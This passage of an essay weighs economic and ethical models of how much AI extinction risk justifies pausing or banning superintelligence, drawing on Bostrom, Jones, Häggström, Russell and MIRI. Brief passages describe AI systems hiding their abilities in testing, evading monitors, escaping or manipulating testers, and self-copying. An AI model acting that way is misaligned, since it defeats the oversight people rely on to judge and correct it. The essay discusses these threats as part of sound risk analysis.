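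Suppose the risk is 30 percent and 2.5 percent of people die in each year of waiting. Those deaths reduce the average person's chance of reaching a good outcome by about 1.75 percentage points. If a year of research before the system exists cuts the risk by a twentieth, that chance rises by only 1.5 points, so waiting is not worthwhile. If a year of work on the finished system halves the risk, the gain is 15 points for the same loss.

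In many of Bostrom's scenarios it is therefore best to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, where the system would normally be five years away, the best plan is to launch it 3.7 years early. Even unreliable tests during the pause help, because developers can launch sooner if the system keeps passing and hold back if it keeps failing.

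The strategy then depends on stopping at the last moment. In Gan's scenario, pausing near the end of the sprint increased the danger because the existing system was already so risky to have around. Bostrom accepts that nearly finished systems could make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make biological weapons, and treats this as a reason to keep the pause short. It is also a reason to doubt that the pause would be as calm and productive as his model requires.

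He is least worried about a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because it ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, and this kind of voluntary pause is not a halt. A government moratorium could last longer, though it might exempt the military or never end. He thinks a tightly enforced global ban is more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere.

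Medical progress made without superintelligence would make longer waits more attractive. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year delay would expose them to about as much risk of death as a delay of less than ten years does now. Bostrom calculates how such progress would affect the best waiting time, but one reader objected that he never estimates how likely it is without superintelligence, although it is the obvious alternative way to save the same lives. The reader is right that a full comparison would need that probability.

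### Priority to the worst off

Age and health affect how long a person should want to wait. If research lowers the risk by 5 percent a year, someone who expects to live five more years should want a launch at any risk below about 79 percent. Someone who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait until the risk falls to about 23 percent. People whose lives are poor or painful also have less to lose and more to gain.

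Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, should therefore usually favour an earlier launch than the average would suggest. Bostrom considers one view with the opposite implication, that a life is more or less complete at about seventy and further years add little. On that view the young are worse off, because they might never reach seventy, and they should prefer to wait. He thinks the view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now tend to come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

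### Objections to counting only people alive today

The mathematician Olle Häggström has written about AI risk for many years and counts Bostrom among the thinkers who influenced him most. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects most of all to leaving out future generations, and also to measuring people's interests by their wellbeing instead of by what they want. He thinks most people would find it absurd to be asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000. He also faults the paper for not mentioning consent.

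Bostrom does say in the paper that he takes a person-affecting perspective and leaves the impersonal one for later. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown conclusions that policymakers might still act on. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for publishing the person-affecting half of the analysis first, since the other half might come too late.

Bostrom answered similar complaints in an online discussion of the paper. He thinks the person-affecting view may be one part of a more complicated view, so its implications are worth working out, but he does not claim that it is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. His earlier work had explored the implications of the impersonal view, and he cut a section on that view from this paper to save space. The paper also states that its analysis does not by itself support any policy. This is a reasonable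 way to do philosophy, although a slogan about when to go fast and when to slow down will sound like advice.

Critics in the same discussion argued that existing people care whether humanity continues after they die. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on future generations, and often leave those generations with the debts. This shows that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but not that they are indifferent to extinction.

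Giving even a little weight to future people can change the result a lot. One reader modified the model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, this change lengthens the optimal wait from 9 years to about 22 and lowers the risk at launch from 32 percent to 16 percent.

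The same reader pointed out that, in the model, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of a random 97 percent of people. Most of us would find it monstrous to kill 97 percent of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Yet anyone who cares about humanity's future should find the gamble even worse, because the killing would at least leave survivors. Bostrom answered that the first model is meant only to show when launching raises life expectancy, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He added that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same. This answers the charge that he favours taking such a risk, but it does not make life expectancy a good guide to a gamble with everyone's lives.

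Other readers thought a failed launch could be worse than death, for example if a few powerful people used AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The model does not count failure as worse than death. Bostrom mentions uncertainty in the other direction, since a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

### How risk aversion works

Economists usually start with consumption instead of lifespan. Risk aversion measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Suppose someone who lives on $50,000 a year can take a coin flip that would raise this to $100,000 on heads and lower it on tails. The lowest income they would accept on tails shows how risk-averse they are.

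| Risk aversion | Lowest acceptable income on tails |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0 |
| 1 | $25,000 |
| 2 | about $33,300 |
| 3 | about $37,800 |

A person with a risk aversion of 0 cares only about the average outcome. At 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of income is worth the same, so wellbeing can rise without limit. Above 1, each doubling is worth less than the one before, and wellbeing can't exceed a fixed ceiling, however rich the person becomes. This difference matters when AI could bring almost unlimited wealth but could also kill everyone.

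### How much risk is fast growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, first imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction in each year of use. Society can decide when to switch it off. With a risk aversion of 1, society should run it for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a total risk of 4 percent. With a risk aversion of 3, it should accept a total risk of only 2 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should not use the AI at any of these levels of risk aversion.

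To compare lives with money, Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the average American's yearly consumption. The multiple is lower for poorer people, so they gain more from growth relative to what they risk. With a risk aversion of 2 and a yearly extinction risk of 2 percent, the average American should want the AI shut off immediately, while someone who consumes half as much should want to keep it running for a while. Richer people should be more cautious, which matches Bostrom's point about the badly off.

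In Jones's second model, society faces a risk of extinction only once, when it adopts the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. "Infinite wealth" means that consumption immediately becomes unlimited, and halving the death rate raises the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
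|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 7% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 3% | 27% | 27% |

The ceiling on wellbeing explains why infinite wealth is worth so little in the lower rows. With a risk aversion of 2, Jones's assumptions put current wellbeing at 6 out of a maximum of 7. If consumption would otherwise stay constant, moving at once from 6 to 7 justifies a risk of one in seven, or 14 percent. But after discounting later years, ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would deliver about half of that gain anyway, so the acceptable risk is only 7 percent. With a risk aversion of 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite wealth. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and prefers values above 1.

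The model puts no such ceiling on the value of longer lives. Jones discounts future wellbeing by 1 percent a year and adds a 1 percent annual death rate. If AI halves the death rate, the combined rate falls from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, and a future of any given quality becomes a third more valuable. That gain alone justifies a 25 percent risk. Bostrom's 97 percent comes from similar reasoning, with a far larger fall in the death rate and no discounting.

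Giving the future more weight makes these results more extreme. If AI has no effect on death rates, a planner who hardly discounts the future and has a risk aversion of 2 should accept a risk of at most 3 percent for infinite wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, that cutoff rises to 91 percent, because many future generations would enjoy longer lives. Concern for the future seems to support such a large gamble only because the alternative in the model is never to use AI, which would leave all those generations with shorter lives. A temporary halt would not deny all of them longer lives. Jones notes that it may be better to wait for a safer AI even when the risk is below his cutoffs.

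He also acknowledges that his planner treats the death of a tenth of the population as no better than a 10 percent chance of extinction. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and the cutoffs would be lower if the model reflected that.

### A threshold below 1 percent

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives the lowest thresholds. It considers AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people and then takes over the important decisions. In the paper's main case, growth rises from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, the discount rate is 3 percent and risk aversion is 1.5. A planner acting for humanity should then develop the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent.

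They also consider an AI that starts out aligned but cannot correct its goals when circumstances change, and so causes extinction 50 years later. The planner should tolerate up to a 1.2 percent chance of this, along with a tiny risk of immediate extinction. If extinction were certain but delayed, the growth would be worth having only if it lasted at least 196 years.

Changing only risk aversion moves the highest acceptable risk from 0.28 percent to 45 percent with a value of 1, or to about 0.001 percent with a value of 2. At 0.7, any risk short of certainty is acceptable. Growiec and Prettner point out that economists estimate risk aversion from ordinary choices about consumption, and that nobody knows how well these estimates describe humanity's willingness to risk extinction. They also worry that the few leaders who decide may be much less cautious than the average person.

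The value they place on life matters at least as much. In their model, life at bare subsistence is worth nothing, and their thresholds imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence amount. A year of life is then worth more than 400 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. Using Jones's value and changing nothing else raises the main threshold from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Six may be too low, since it is estimated from the small risks people take at work or on the road, but 400 implies that an American should value a year of life at more than $16 million.

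Growiec and Prettner also leave out medical benefits, which they accept would make the gamble more attractive. Together, these choices make 0.28 percent look like the bottom of the plausible range rather than a best estimate.

### Paying to lower the risk

A low tolerance for risk does not by itself justify a halt, because spending on safety might reduce the risk more cheaply. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes AI development will go ahead and asks how much of national income should go towards making it safer. US agencies value an average life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly income per head of about $85,000.

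How much to spend also depends on how far spending reduces the risk. The main case assumes a 1 percent risk over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of national income every year for the decade. If the risk is 0.5 percent, the figure is 8.3 percent. It falls to zero only when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. These results give no weight to future generations.

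Jones recalls that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of national income during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he does not claim that this was the right amount. His results strongly support taking even a low estimate of the risk from AI seriously, but they do not support a halt in particular, because his model does not include one. A halt would have to lower the risk more than research and security would for the same sacrifice.

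Growiec and Prettner reach even larger figures. With a risk aversion of 1, people should be willing to give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Nobody could spend that much productively on safety research, so such figures measure how bad extinction would be but are of little use as a budget.

### When would rival states agree to stop?

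All these models have a single planner, but a real halt needs the agreement of states that may care mostly about themselves. Suppose two equally matched states are racing, and each values its present position at 1. Unless AI destroys them both, the winner's position rises to 2 and the loser's falls to 0.5. If p is the probability that AI destroys them, each state can expect 1.25 × (1 − p) from the race. Both should therefore prefer a moratorium that removes the risk completely whenever p is above 20 percent.

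A state that is ahead will agree to a moratorium only at a higher risk. If its chance of winning is 90 percent, it should agree only when p is above 46 percent, while its rival should want a moratorium even if there is no risk.

The possibility of cheating makes agreement harder still. If one state stops and the other can secretly continue and be sure of winning, the cheat can expect 2 × (1 − p), which is better than keeping to the agreement unless p is above 50 percent. Between 20 and 50 percent, two equally matched states would both be better off with a moratorium but could not trust each other to keep it without inspections. Good verification can therefore make a moratorium workable at a much lower estimate of the risk.

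### The thresholds compared

In the table, the threshold is the risk above which stopping is better than going ahead. Some rows compare going ahead with a permanent ban and others with a temporary halt, so the thresholds are not all directly comparable.

| Model | Whose welfare counts | Main assumptions | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, now or never | People alive today | Life expectancy rises from 40 years to 1,400 | 97% |
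| The same, with discounting | People alive today | Each year counts 3% less than the year before | 44% |
| Bostrom, now or later | People alive today | Research lowers the risk by 5% a year; no discounting | 32% |
| The same, with faster research | People alive today | Research lowers the risk by 20% a year | 10% |
| Jones, now or never | Present and future people, with discounting | Growth of 10%; risk aversion of 2 | 5% |
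| The same, with longer lives | Present and future people, with discounting | AI also halves the death rate | 29% |
| Growiec and Prettner, now or never | Humanity as a whole, with discounting | Growth of 30%; risk aversion of 1.5; immediate extinction | 0.28% |
| The same, with Jones's value of life | Humanity as a whole, with discounting | A year of life is worth six years' consumption | about 16% |
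| Jones, safety spending | People alive today | AI development goes ahead; 1% risk over ten years | none; spend 15.8% of income a year |
| Two equal states, with verification | Each state's own | Winner's position doubles and loser's halves | 20% |
| Two equal states, without verification | Each state's own | A state that cheats is sure to win | 50% |

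## Limits on acceptable risk that do not rest on expected value

Decision models compare the possible harms of AI with its possible benefits. Some people reject this comparison because they think nobody may impose certain risks on others, however large the expected gain. Most of us think it would be wrong to play Russian roulette with a stranger's head, even if the stranger would become very rich by surviving. If frontier AI carries a risk of that kind, a moderate or even low estimate of the probability of catastrophe could justify a halt without any calculation of what we would lose by delaying.

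The argument has three premises. First, there is a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe that anyone may create. Second, developers must show that they are below it, so uncertainty counts against them. Third, the people exposed to the danger have not agreed to it. Someone who accepts these premises can support a halt without a confident p(doom), as long as they have good reason to think that the risk might be above the ceiling.

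The AI safety researcher David Scott Krueger (2026) makes this kind of argument in a January essay calling for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. He says other measures may reduce the risk of extinction, "but not to an acceptable level". Krueger thinks extinction "could be more likely than not", but his argument would work just as well for someone who put the risk at 10 percent, provided that nothing short of a ban could reduce it to an acceptable level. He does not say what level is acceptable, or how he knows that a ban would achieve it.

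### Ceilings for reactors, aircraft and the atomic bomb

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the two main risk targets the agency uses for operating reactors. The chance of damage to a reactor's core should be below 1 in 10,000 a year, and the chance of a large release of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate should be below 1 in 100,000 a year. If a hundred reactors each just met the first target, there would be about one core damage accident per century. For new designs, the industry adopted a core damage target ten times stricter.

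For airliners, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives a limit of about one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness traces this limit to the accident record. Faults in aircraft systems had caused about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and the new objective was fewer than one in the same number of hours. Dividing that among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures gives one in a billion for each. The FAA's limits get stricter as the harm gets worse, so a failure that might kill only a few people can be a hundred times as likely.

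The nearest precedent for a risk to everyone comes from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could fuse the nitrogen in the air and set the whole atmosphere on fire. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. In an interview that the writer Pearl Buck published in 1959, Compton recalled the limit he had applied. According to Nautilus, he wanted the project to go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* cites the same interview but gives the limit as slightly under one in three million, which is nine times lower.

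The number is doubtful because it rests on an interview given 14 years after the test. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was never any chance of ignition. Still, the remark Buck attributed to Compton expresses the idea of a ceiling well. According to Buck, Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", which means that even winning the war could not justify a risk above his limit.

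### Russell's limit for AI

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, proposed a figure for AI when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in December 2025. He said the extinction risk that humanity would accept as reasonable was closer to "1 in 100 million per year", about the same as the background risk from asteroids (quoted in PC Gamer, *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*). A month later he told Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable level was presumably zero. Taken literally, zero would rule out almost everything people do, so the first figure is more useful.

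| Limit | Highest acceptable risk | How many times larger 10% is | The same, if the 10% is spread over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor core damage (NRC) | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Large early release (NRC) | 1 in 100,000 a year | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| One catastrophic aircraft failure (FAA) | 1 in a billion per flight hour | 100 million | about 1,000 |
| Atmospheric ignition (Nautilus) | 3 in a million, once | about 33,000 | does not apply |
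| Atmospheric ignition (Horgan) | 1 in 3 million, once | 300,000 | does not apply |
| Extinction from AI (Russell) | 1 in 100 million a year | 10 million | 1 million |

At face value, a 10 percent risk is three to eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above these limits. Koch, in *Germansplaining*, reports that Russell uses a factor of 10 million. But this compares a total risk with a yearly one. A 10 percent risk spread evenly over a decade is about 1 percent a year, or roughly one in a million per hour, so the last column gives a fairer comparison. The gap is still a factor of at least 100, and the harm would be far worse than the harms these limits cover. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, for example, wrecked a reactor core without killing anyone at the time.

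These targets are weaker evidence for an absolute ceiling than they seem, because regulators set them partly by weighing costs and alternatives. The NRC told its staff in 2000 that its safety goals were "goals" and not limits. In 1980 its advisory committee proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity, after estimating that coal pollution killed between 10 and 200 people for the same output. The closest thing to an absolute limit in US nuclear law is the requirement of "adequate protection" of the public, because the NRC considers cost only for measures that go beyond it. But the Atomic Energy Act does not define adequate protection, so the requirement sets no numerical limit.

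Existing practice gives firmer support to placing the burden of proof on developers. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell told the US Senate that developers should have to show regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, as makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines already do.

### Consent and repeated risks

Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge that has begun to open. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no. He compares the driver's choice with that of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release GPT-5. The risk from a new AI model is unknown, the stakes are far larger, and the driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked almost nobody. Häggström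 thinks all three differences increase Altman's duty to hold back.

The second difference is debatable, because the benefits are larger too. If one of the passengers were bleeding to death and the hospital were across the bridge, many people would tell the driver to jump, though they would expect him to ask the passengers first.

Informed consent is harder to apply to eight billion people. In medicine, it gives each patient a veto. If everyone had a veto over AI, a single refusal would stop it, and the same rule would have stopped most of the technology that made the world rich. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

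This makes consent a different premise from a ceiling on risk. A well-informed electorate could vote to accept a 10 percent risk, though Americans could not consent for the other people exposed. People dying of diseases that AI might cure could also object that nobody asked them about a halt. The best answer is that a later vote could reverse a halt but not extinction. The lack of consent therefore supports stopping until people have had a say, but it does not settle what they should decide.

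Häggström borrows the term "Faust parameter" from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. It means the highest chance of extinction at which a person would let AI development continue. Aaronson puts his own at 2 percent, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström does not give a number, but says his is far below the current risk, which he thinks is well into double digits.

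He also warns against applying the limit to one release at a time. If each new model carried a separate 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2 percent, each release would have to carry a risk of less than 0.06 percent.

*On extinction risk over time and AI* argues that if humanity is ever willing to risk extinction for some benefit, it will find reasons to do so again and again until it goes extinct, so it has to refuse now. This doesn't follow if the risks shrink fast enough. A 1 percent risk followed by others each half as large as the last would never add up to more than 2 percent. One reader also pointed out that a successful superintelligence might end the series of risks by making the world safe. The essay allows for this, and says the gamble would be acceptable if AI convincingly lowered the overall risk of extinction,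 or if the alternative were worse, such as a permanent global tyranny.

### A judgement is not a failure rate

Reactor and aircraft targets apply to calculated frequencies of well-defined events, while a p(doom) is a personal judgement. Russell admitted in his testimony that he did not know where other experts' figures came from and that it was very difficult to put a reliable percentage on the risk. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects that "AI" is too vague to count as a hazard. A risk analyst would want to know what exactly might happen, who is exposed to it, and how vulnerable they are.

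One reply is that the industrial numbers are less certain than they look. Serious reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to measure their frequency directly, so they estimate it from models. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has called such calculations unrealistic, partly because they ignored the danger from spent fuel. The NRC's advisers accepted in 1979 that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision. The FAA likewise says that numerical analysis alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable. But these models at least start from parts that engineers have tested, and estimates of p(doom) have no similar basis.

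A better reply is to put the burden of proof on the developer. If nobody can measure the risk, the developer cannot show that it is below the ceiling. On its own, this rule would let anyone stop any project by imagining a disaster, so there must first be a credible reason for concern.

The physicists of the Manhattan Project show how developers might meet such a burden without any record of past failures. Nautilus recounts that Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin calculated from known physics that the atmosphere would not ignite, even on very generous assumptions about the explosion's temperature. In their report, they still recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Häggström finds it alarming that the test went ahead regardless. However, the report dates from 1946, the year after the test, so its caution is weak evidence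 of what the physicists believed beforehand. AI developers have no comparable theory for calculating that a more capable model is safe, and many of them think the danger is real.

### Refusing a technology also costs lives

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who may die without it. Defenders of a limit on acceptable risk can answer that a surgeon needs the patient's permission, and that failing to rescue someone is not as bad as killing them. Russell adds that many of the promised benefits do not require AI that surpasses humans. The protein-folding models recognised by a 2024 Nobel Prize, for example, were specialised tools.

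The distinction between killing and failing to rescue does less to justify a halt when a government imposes it. The government would be preventing other people from attempting a rescue, which is harder to excuse than not attempting one itself.

Very low ceilings are also hard to justify by counting the lives of people alive today. A risk of 1 in 100 million a year to eight billion people amounts to 80 expected deaths a year, while about 60 million people die each year from all causes. An AI system that carried ten times that risk but prevented one in every 10,000 of those deaths would save about 6,000 lives a year, compared with 800 expected deaths, and Russell's ceiling would still forbid it. The case for such a strict limit must therefore rest on something else, such as the loss of all future generations or the view that extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths.

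Häggström similarly calculates that a one-in-a-million risk means 8,000 expected deaths, an "awful lot of corpses" for one product. But he is unwilling to base a prohibition on this calculation alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions.

### Does the ceiling forbid the status quo?

Carlsmith guesses that causes other than AI carry a 0.1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per year, which is 100,000 times Russell's limit. If the limit applied to humanity's total risk, a world without superintelligence would exceed it too.

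The usual solution is to apply the limit only to risks that somebody adds, as the NRC's targets apply to each reactor. This works well enough for a single developer but causes problems in a race. In Carlsmith's example, one country raises the chance of extinction from 50 to 60 percent by stopping alone. A limit on the danger each country creates would still require it to stop, while a limit on the total danger would not. It is hard to see why a government should follow the first rule if doing so would make its own citizens more likely to die.

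Russell's proposals avoid this because they would bind everyone. Fortune (2026) reports his view that the heads of the main AI companies want to disarm but cannot do so alone, since competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them. NDTV reports that he has asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence. Enforcing those levels for AI that anyone in the world could build would require international action, so a ceiling on risk does not remove the practical problems of a halt.

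### Can anyone prove one in a million?

A developer would need about 3 million years without a catastrophe to show from experience alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a yearly risk is below one in a million. Engineers avoid needing such a long record by combining safeguards. If a reactor core melts once in 10,000 years and the containment then fails one time in ten, a large radioactive release happens once in 100,000 years. The NRC's advisers set separate targets for preventing accidents and containing them because they doubted that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency of melting, given the possibility of sabotage and earthquakes.

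The multiplication is valid only if the same cause is unlikely to defeat both safeguards. An AI system that can conceal its abilities during testing might also evade the monitors meant to catch it later. Häggström sees such concealment as one of several reasons current tests cannot prove safety. The tests also cover only a small share of the situations a model will meet, and testers have to run the model before they know whether it is safe.

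That last problem is why a ceiling on risk could require a halt to development. Regulators can keep an unproven aircraft from carrying passengers while its makers go on developing it. But if an AI model could escape or manipulate its testers, a ban on release might come too late, and the limit would have to apply to training as well. Someone who thinks developers can contain their models during testing could accept the same ceiling and want only a strict licensing system.

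A supporter of the ceiling can say that a company unable to prove its product safe should not build it. Russell told Handelsblatt that the 2025 statement on superintelligence, with its conditions for going ahead, was not meant as a demand for a ban. But a standard of 1 in 100 million would amount to a ban if nobody could ever meet it. His Senate statement proposes requiring proof that a system will not do certain clearly unacceptable things, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers. These requirements would be easier to check, but he calls them necessary but not sufficient for safety.

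### How low an estimate is enough?

Over ten years, Russell's limit allows a total risk of about 1 in 10 million, the NRC's core damage target would allow 0.1 percent, and Aaronson would accept 2 percent. Every moderate estimate is above all three. Someone might think there is only a 1 percent chance that the pessimists are right, and a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within a decade if they are. Her overall estimate would be 0.1 percent, which is 10,000 times Russell's limit, equal to the NRC's, and well below Aaronson's.

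The argument is most convincing when the estimated risk is a few percent or more. At 0.1 percent, it still works if AI should meet the same standard as a nuclear reactor, which seems reasonable when an accident could kill everyone. Much below that, a ceiling on risk would rule out gambles that would save far more of the people alive today than they endanger, so defending it requires a view about future generations or about why extinction is especially bad.

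A halt may also exceed the limit on acceptable risk. If the risk is 10 percent with continued development and 5 percent with an attempted halt, both options are far above any of these limits, and neither is acceptable under the rule. The sensible fallback is to choose the less dangerous option, which again requires judging whether a halt would lower the risk.

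## The published dispute over whether the case for a ban needs near-certainty

The best-known argument for banning superintelligence comes from people who think it would almost certainly kill everyone. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied AI risk for about two decades, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Several critics agreed that the danger was serious but rejected both the near-certainty and the ban. Their exchanges with MIRI staff are directly relevant to whether a ban can be justified without near-certainty.

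### From the premises to a global ban

MIRI's *The Problem* gives the argument in five steps, which are also the core of the book:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level. Computers are faster than brains and easier to copy and improve, so human-level AI would probably soon lead to superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence would pursue goals persistently, because nothing can finish long and complicated tasks without doing so.
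3. Its goals would be the wrong ones. Developers don't write an AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and many different goals could produce that behaviour.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone. It would not need to hate us, since it could use the resources we live on for something else.
5. Governments therefore have to halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide until researchers know how to align it.

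MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Much of their pessimism comes from their view that developers won't get a second chance. Soares told the podcast host Jon Bateman in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025) that developers can learn a lot from weak AI systems that try to escape and fail, but that the method they settle on has to work the first time they use it on a system that could succeed.

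The claim in the book's title covers only superintelligence built with something like today's techniques and understanding, though the title omits that qualification. The claim is also not meant to express complete certainty. In the book's online supplement, under the heading *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A miracle cure is possible, but they consider death overwhelmingly more likely.

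### What does near-certainty rule out?

The first four steps establish a danger. Justifying a long worldwide ban also requires showing that nothing milder would work, and near-certainty matters most at this step.

One milder remedy is a crash programme of alignment research. MIRI expects it to fail because too few experts can tell a sound proposal from a lethal one, and thinks the work could take several generations of researchers. Another is to let the most careful company or country build superintelligence first, but it makes no difference who builds it if nobody knows how to align it.

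Yudkowsky and Soares give the same answer to a joint international project in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*. They write that a team of alchemists can't turn lead into gold any better than one alchemist can. They also doubt that the head of such a project would keep refusing to build stronger systems for decades. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on its fatal flight after several postponements, and they suspect that managers found another delay too embarrassing. They object to waiting until the danger is clearer because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. They therefore call a long global ban "the only real path forward" in *Resources for Chapter 13*.

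These replies would be much weaker if the estimated risk of catastrophe were moderate. If a careful joint project had an 80 percent chance of success, the comparison with alchemy would fail, and one would have to weigh the project against a ban.

The break-even formula can include such alternatives if we replace p with a, the risk that remains after the best measures short of a halt. If we assume for simplicity that these measures cause no delay, a halt is worthwhile only if the loss from delay is below (a − q) / (1 − q). The table uses invented figures.

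| View | Risk as things stand (p) | With the best alternatives (a) | With an attempted halt (q) | Largest tolerable cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain, and alternatives achieve little | 95% | 94% | 50% | 88% |
| Near-certain, but alternatives work as well as a halt | 95% | 30% | 30% | none |
| Moderate, and alternatives achieve little | 20% | 19% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate, and alternatives work fairly well | 20% | 12% | 10% | about 2% |

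The people in the last two rows have the same p(doom), but one should accept more than four times as much harm from a delay as the other. The book's argument works only if the risk stays high under every alternative. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that it would, which is close to the first row. Pessimism about AI also doesn't lead to a call for a ban by itself. For example, Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky announced in April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that MIRI would pursue "death with dignity".

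### MacAskill's mix of measures

The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, criticised the book on X. He called its proposal extremely unlikely to happen and a distraction from more practical technical and political work. He also thought it could do harm if governments implemented it badly, because stopping the leading developers would let others catch up, leaving more competitors afterwards.

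In a later reply to MIRI's defenders, he put the risk of an AI takeover at perhaps 1 to 40 percent, with his own figure nearer 1 to 10 percent. He recommended an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach that combines many measures that each help a little, including ways to slow the period in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. He believed that Christiano and several other researchers with higher estimates than his shared this general strategy.

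MacAskill is optimistic about the alternatives because he expects humans to align a system slightly more capable than today's, use it to help align the next one, and so on. They would therefore not have to align a superintelligence unaided. He asked how anyone could be confident that all such work would fall short, even with extra time, and that only a global moratorium would make a difference.

MacAskill granted that a person could consistently think the risk was 10 percent and that only a moratorium would lower it, but said he knew nobody who did. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, holds at least part of that view, since he gives a moderate estimate of the risk and calls for a halt. But a supporter of a halt doesn't need to believe that only a moratorium would lower the risk. If other measures would cut a 10 percent risk to 6 percent, and an attempted halt would cut it to 3 percent,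 the halt would be worth a loss of up to about 3 percent from delay. Even a long halt would lose far less than that on Bostrom's 2003 assumptions.

A separate belief about the pace of AI progress may better explain MacAskill's opposition to an immediate halt. He said he went back and forth on whether faster progress was good at present, but leaned towards thinking it mildly good. He argued that if AI systems learn to do AI research while computing power is still scarce, the shortage will slow later progress, and society will have noticed the danger earlier. Someone who believes this should doubt that an immediate halt lowers the risk, whether the risk is 1 percent or 40 percent.

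MacAskill also worried about the effect of campaigning for a ban. He had once failed to win over a potential donor who was rich enough to double philanthropic spending on AI safety, because the donor equated AI safety with stopping AI and thought that would never happen. One reader answered that anyone who took the danger seriously would want to try to stop AI anyway, and that MacAskill's easier measures would not get the risk below 50 percent, let alone to a comfortable 0.1 percent. If the reader is right, the donor's money would have done little good, so the anecdote shows that campaigning for a ban is a mistake only if one already agrees with MacAskill about the alternatives.

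### Is the exact risk beside the point?

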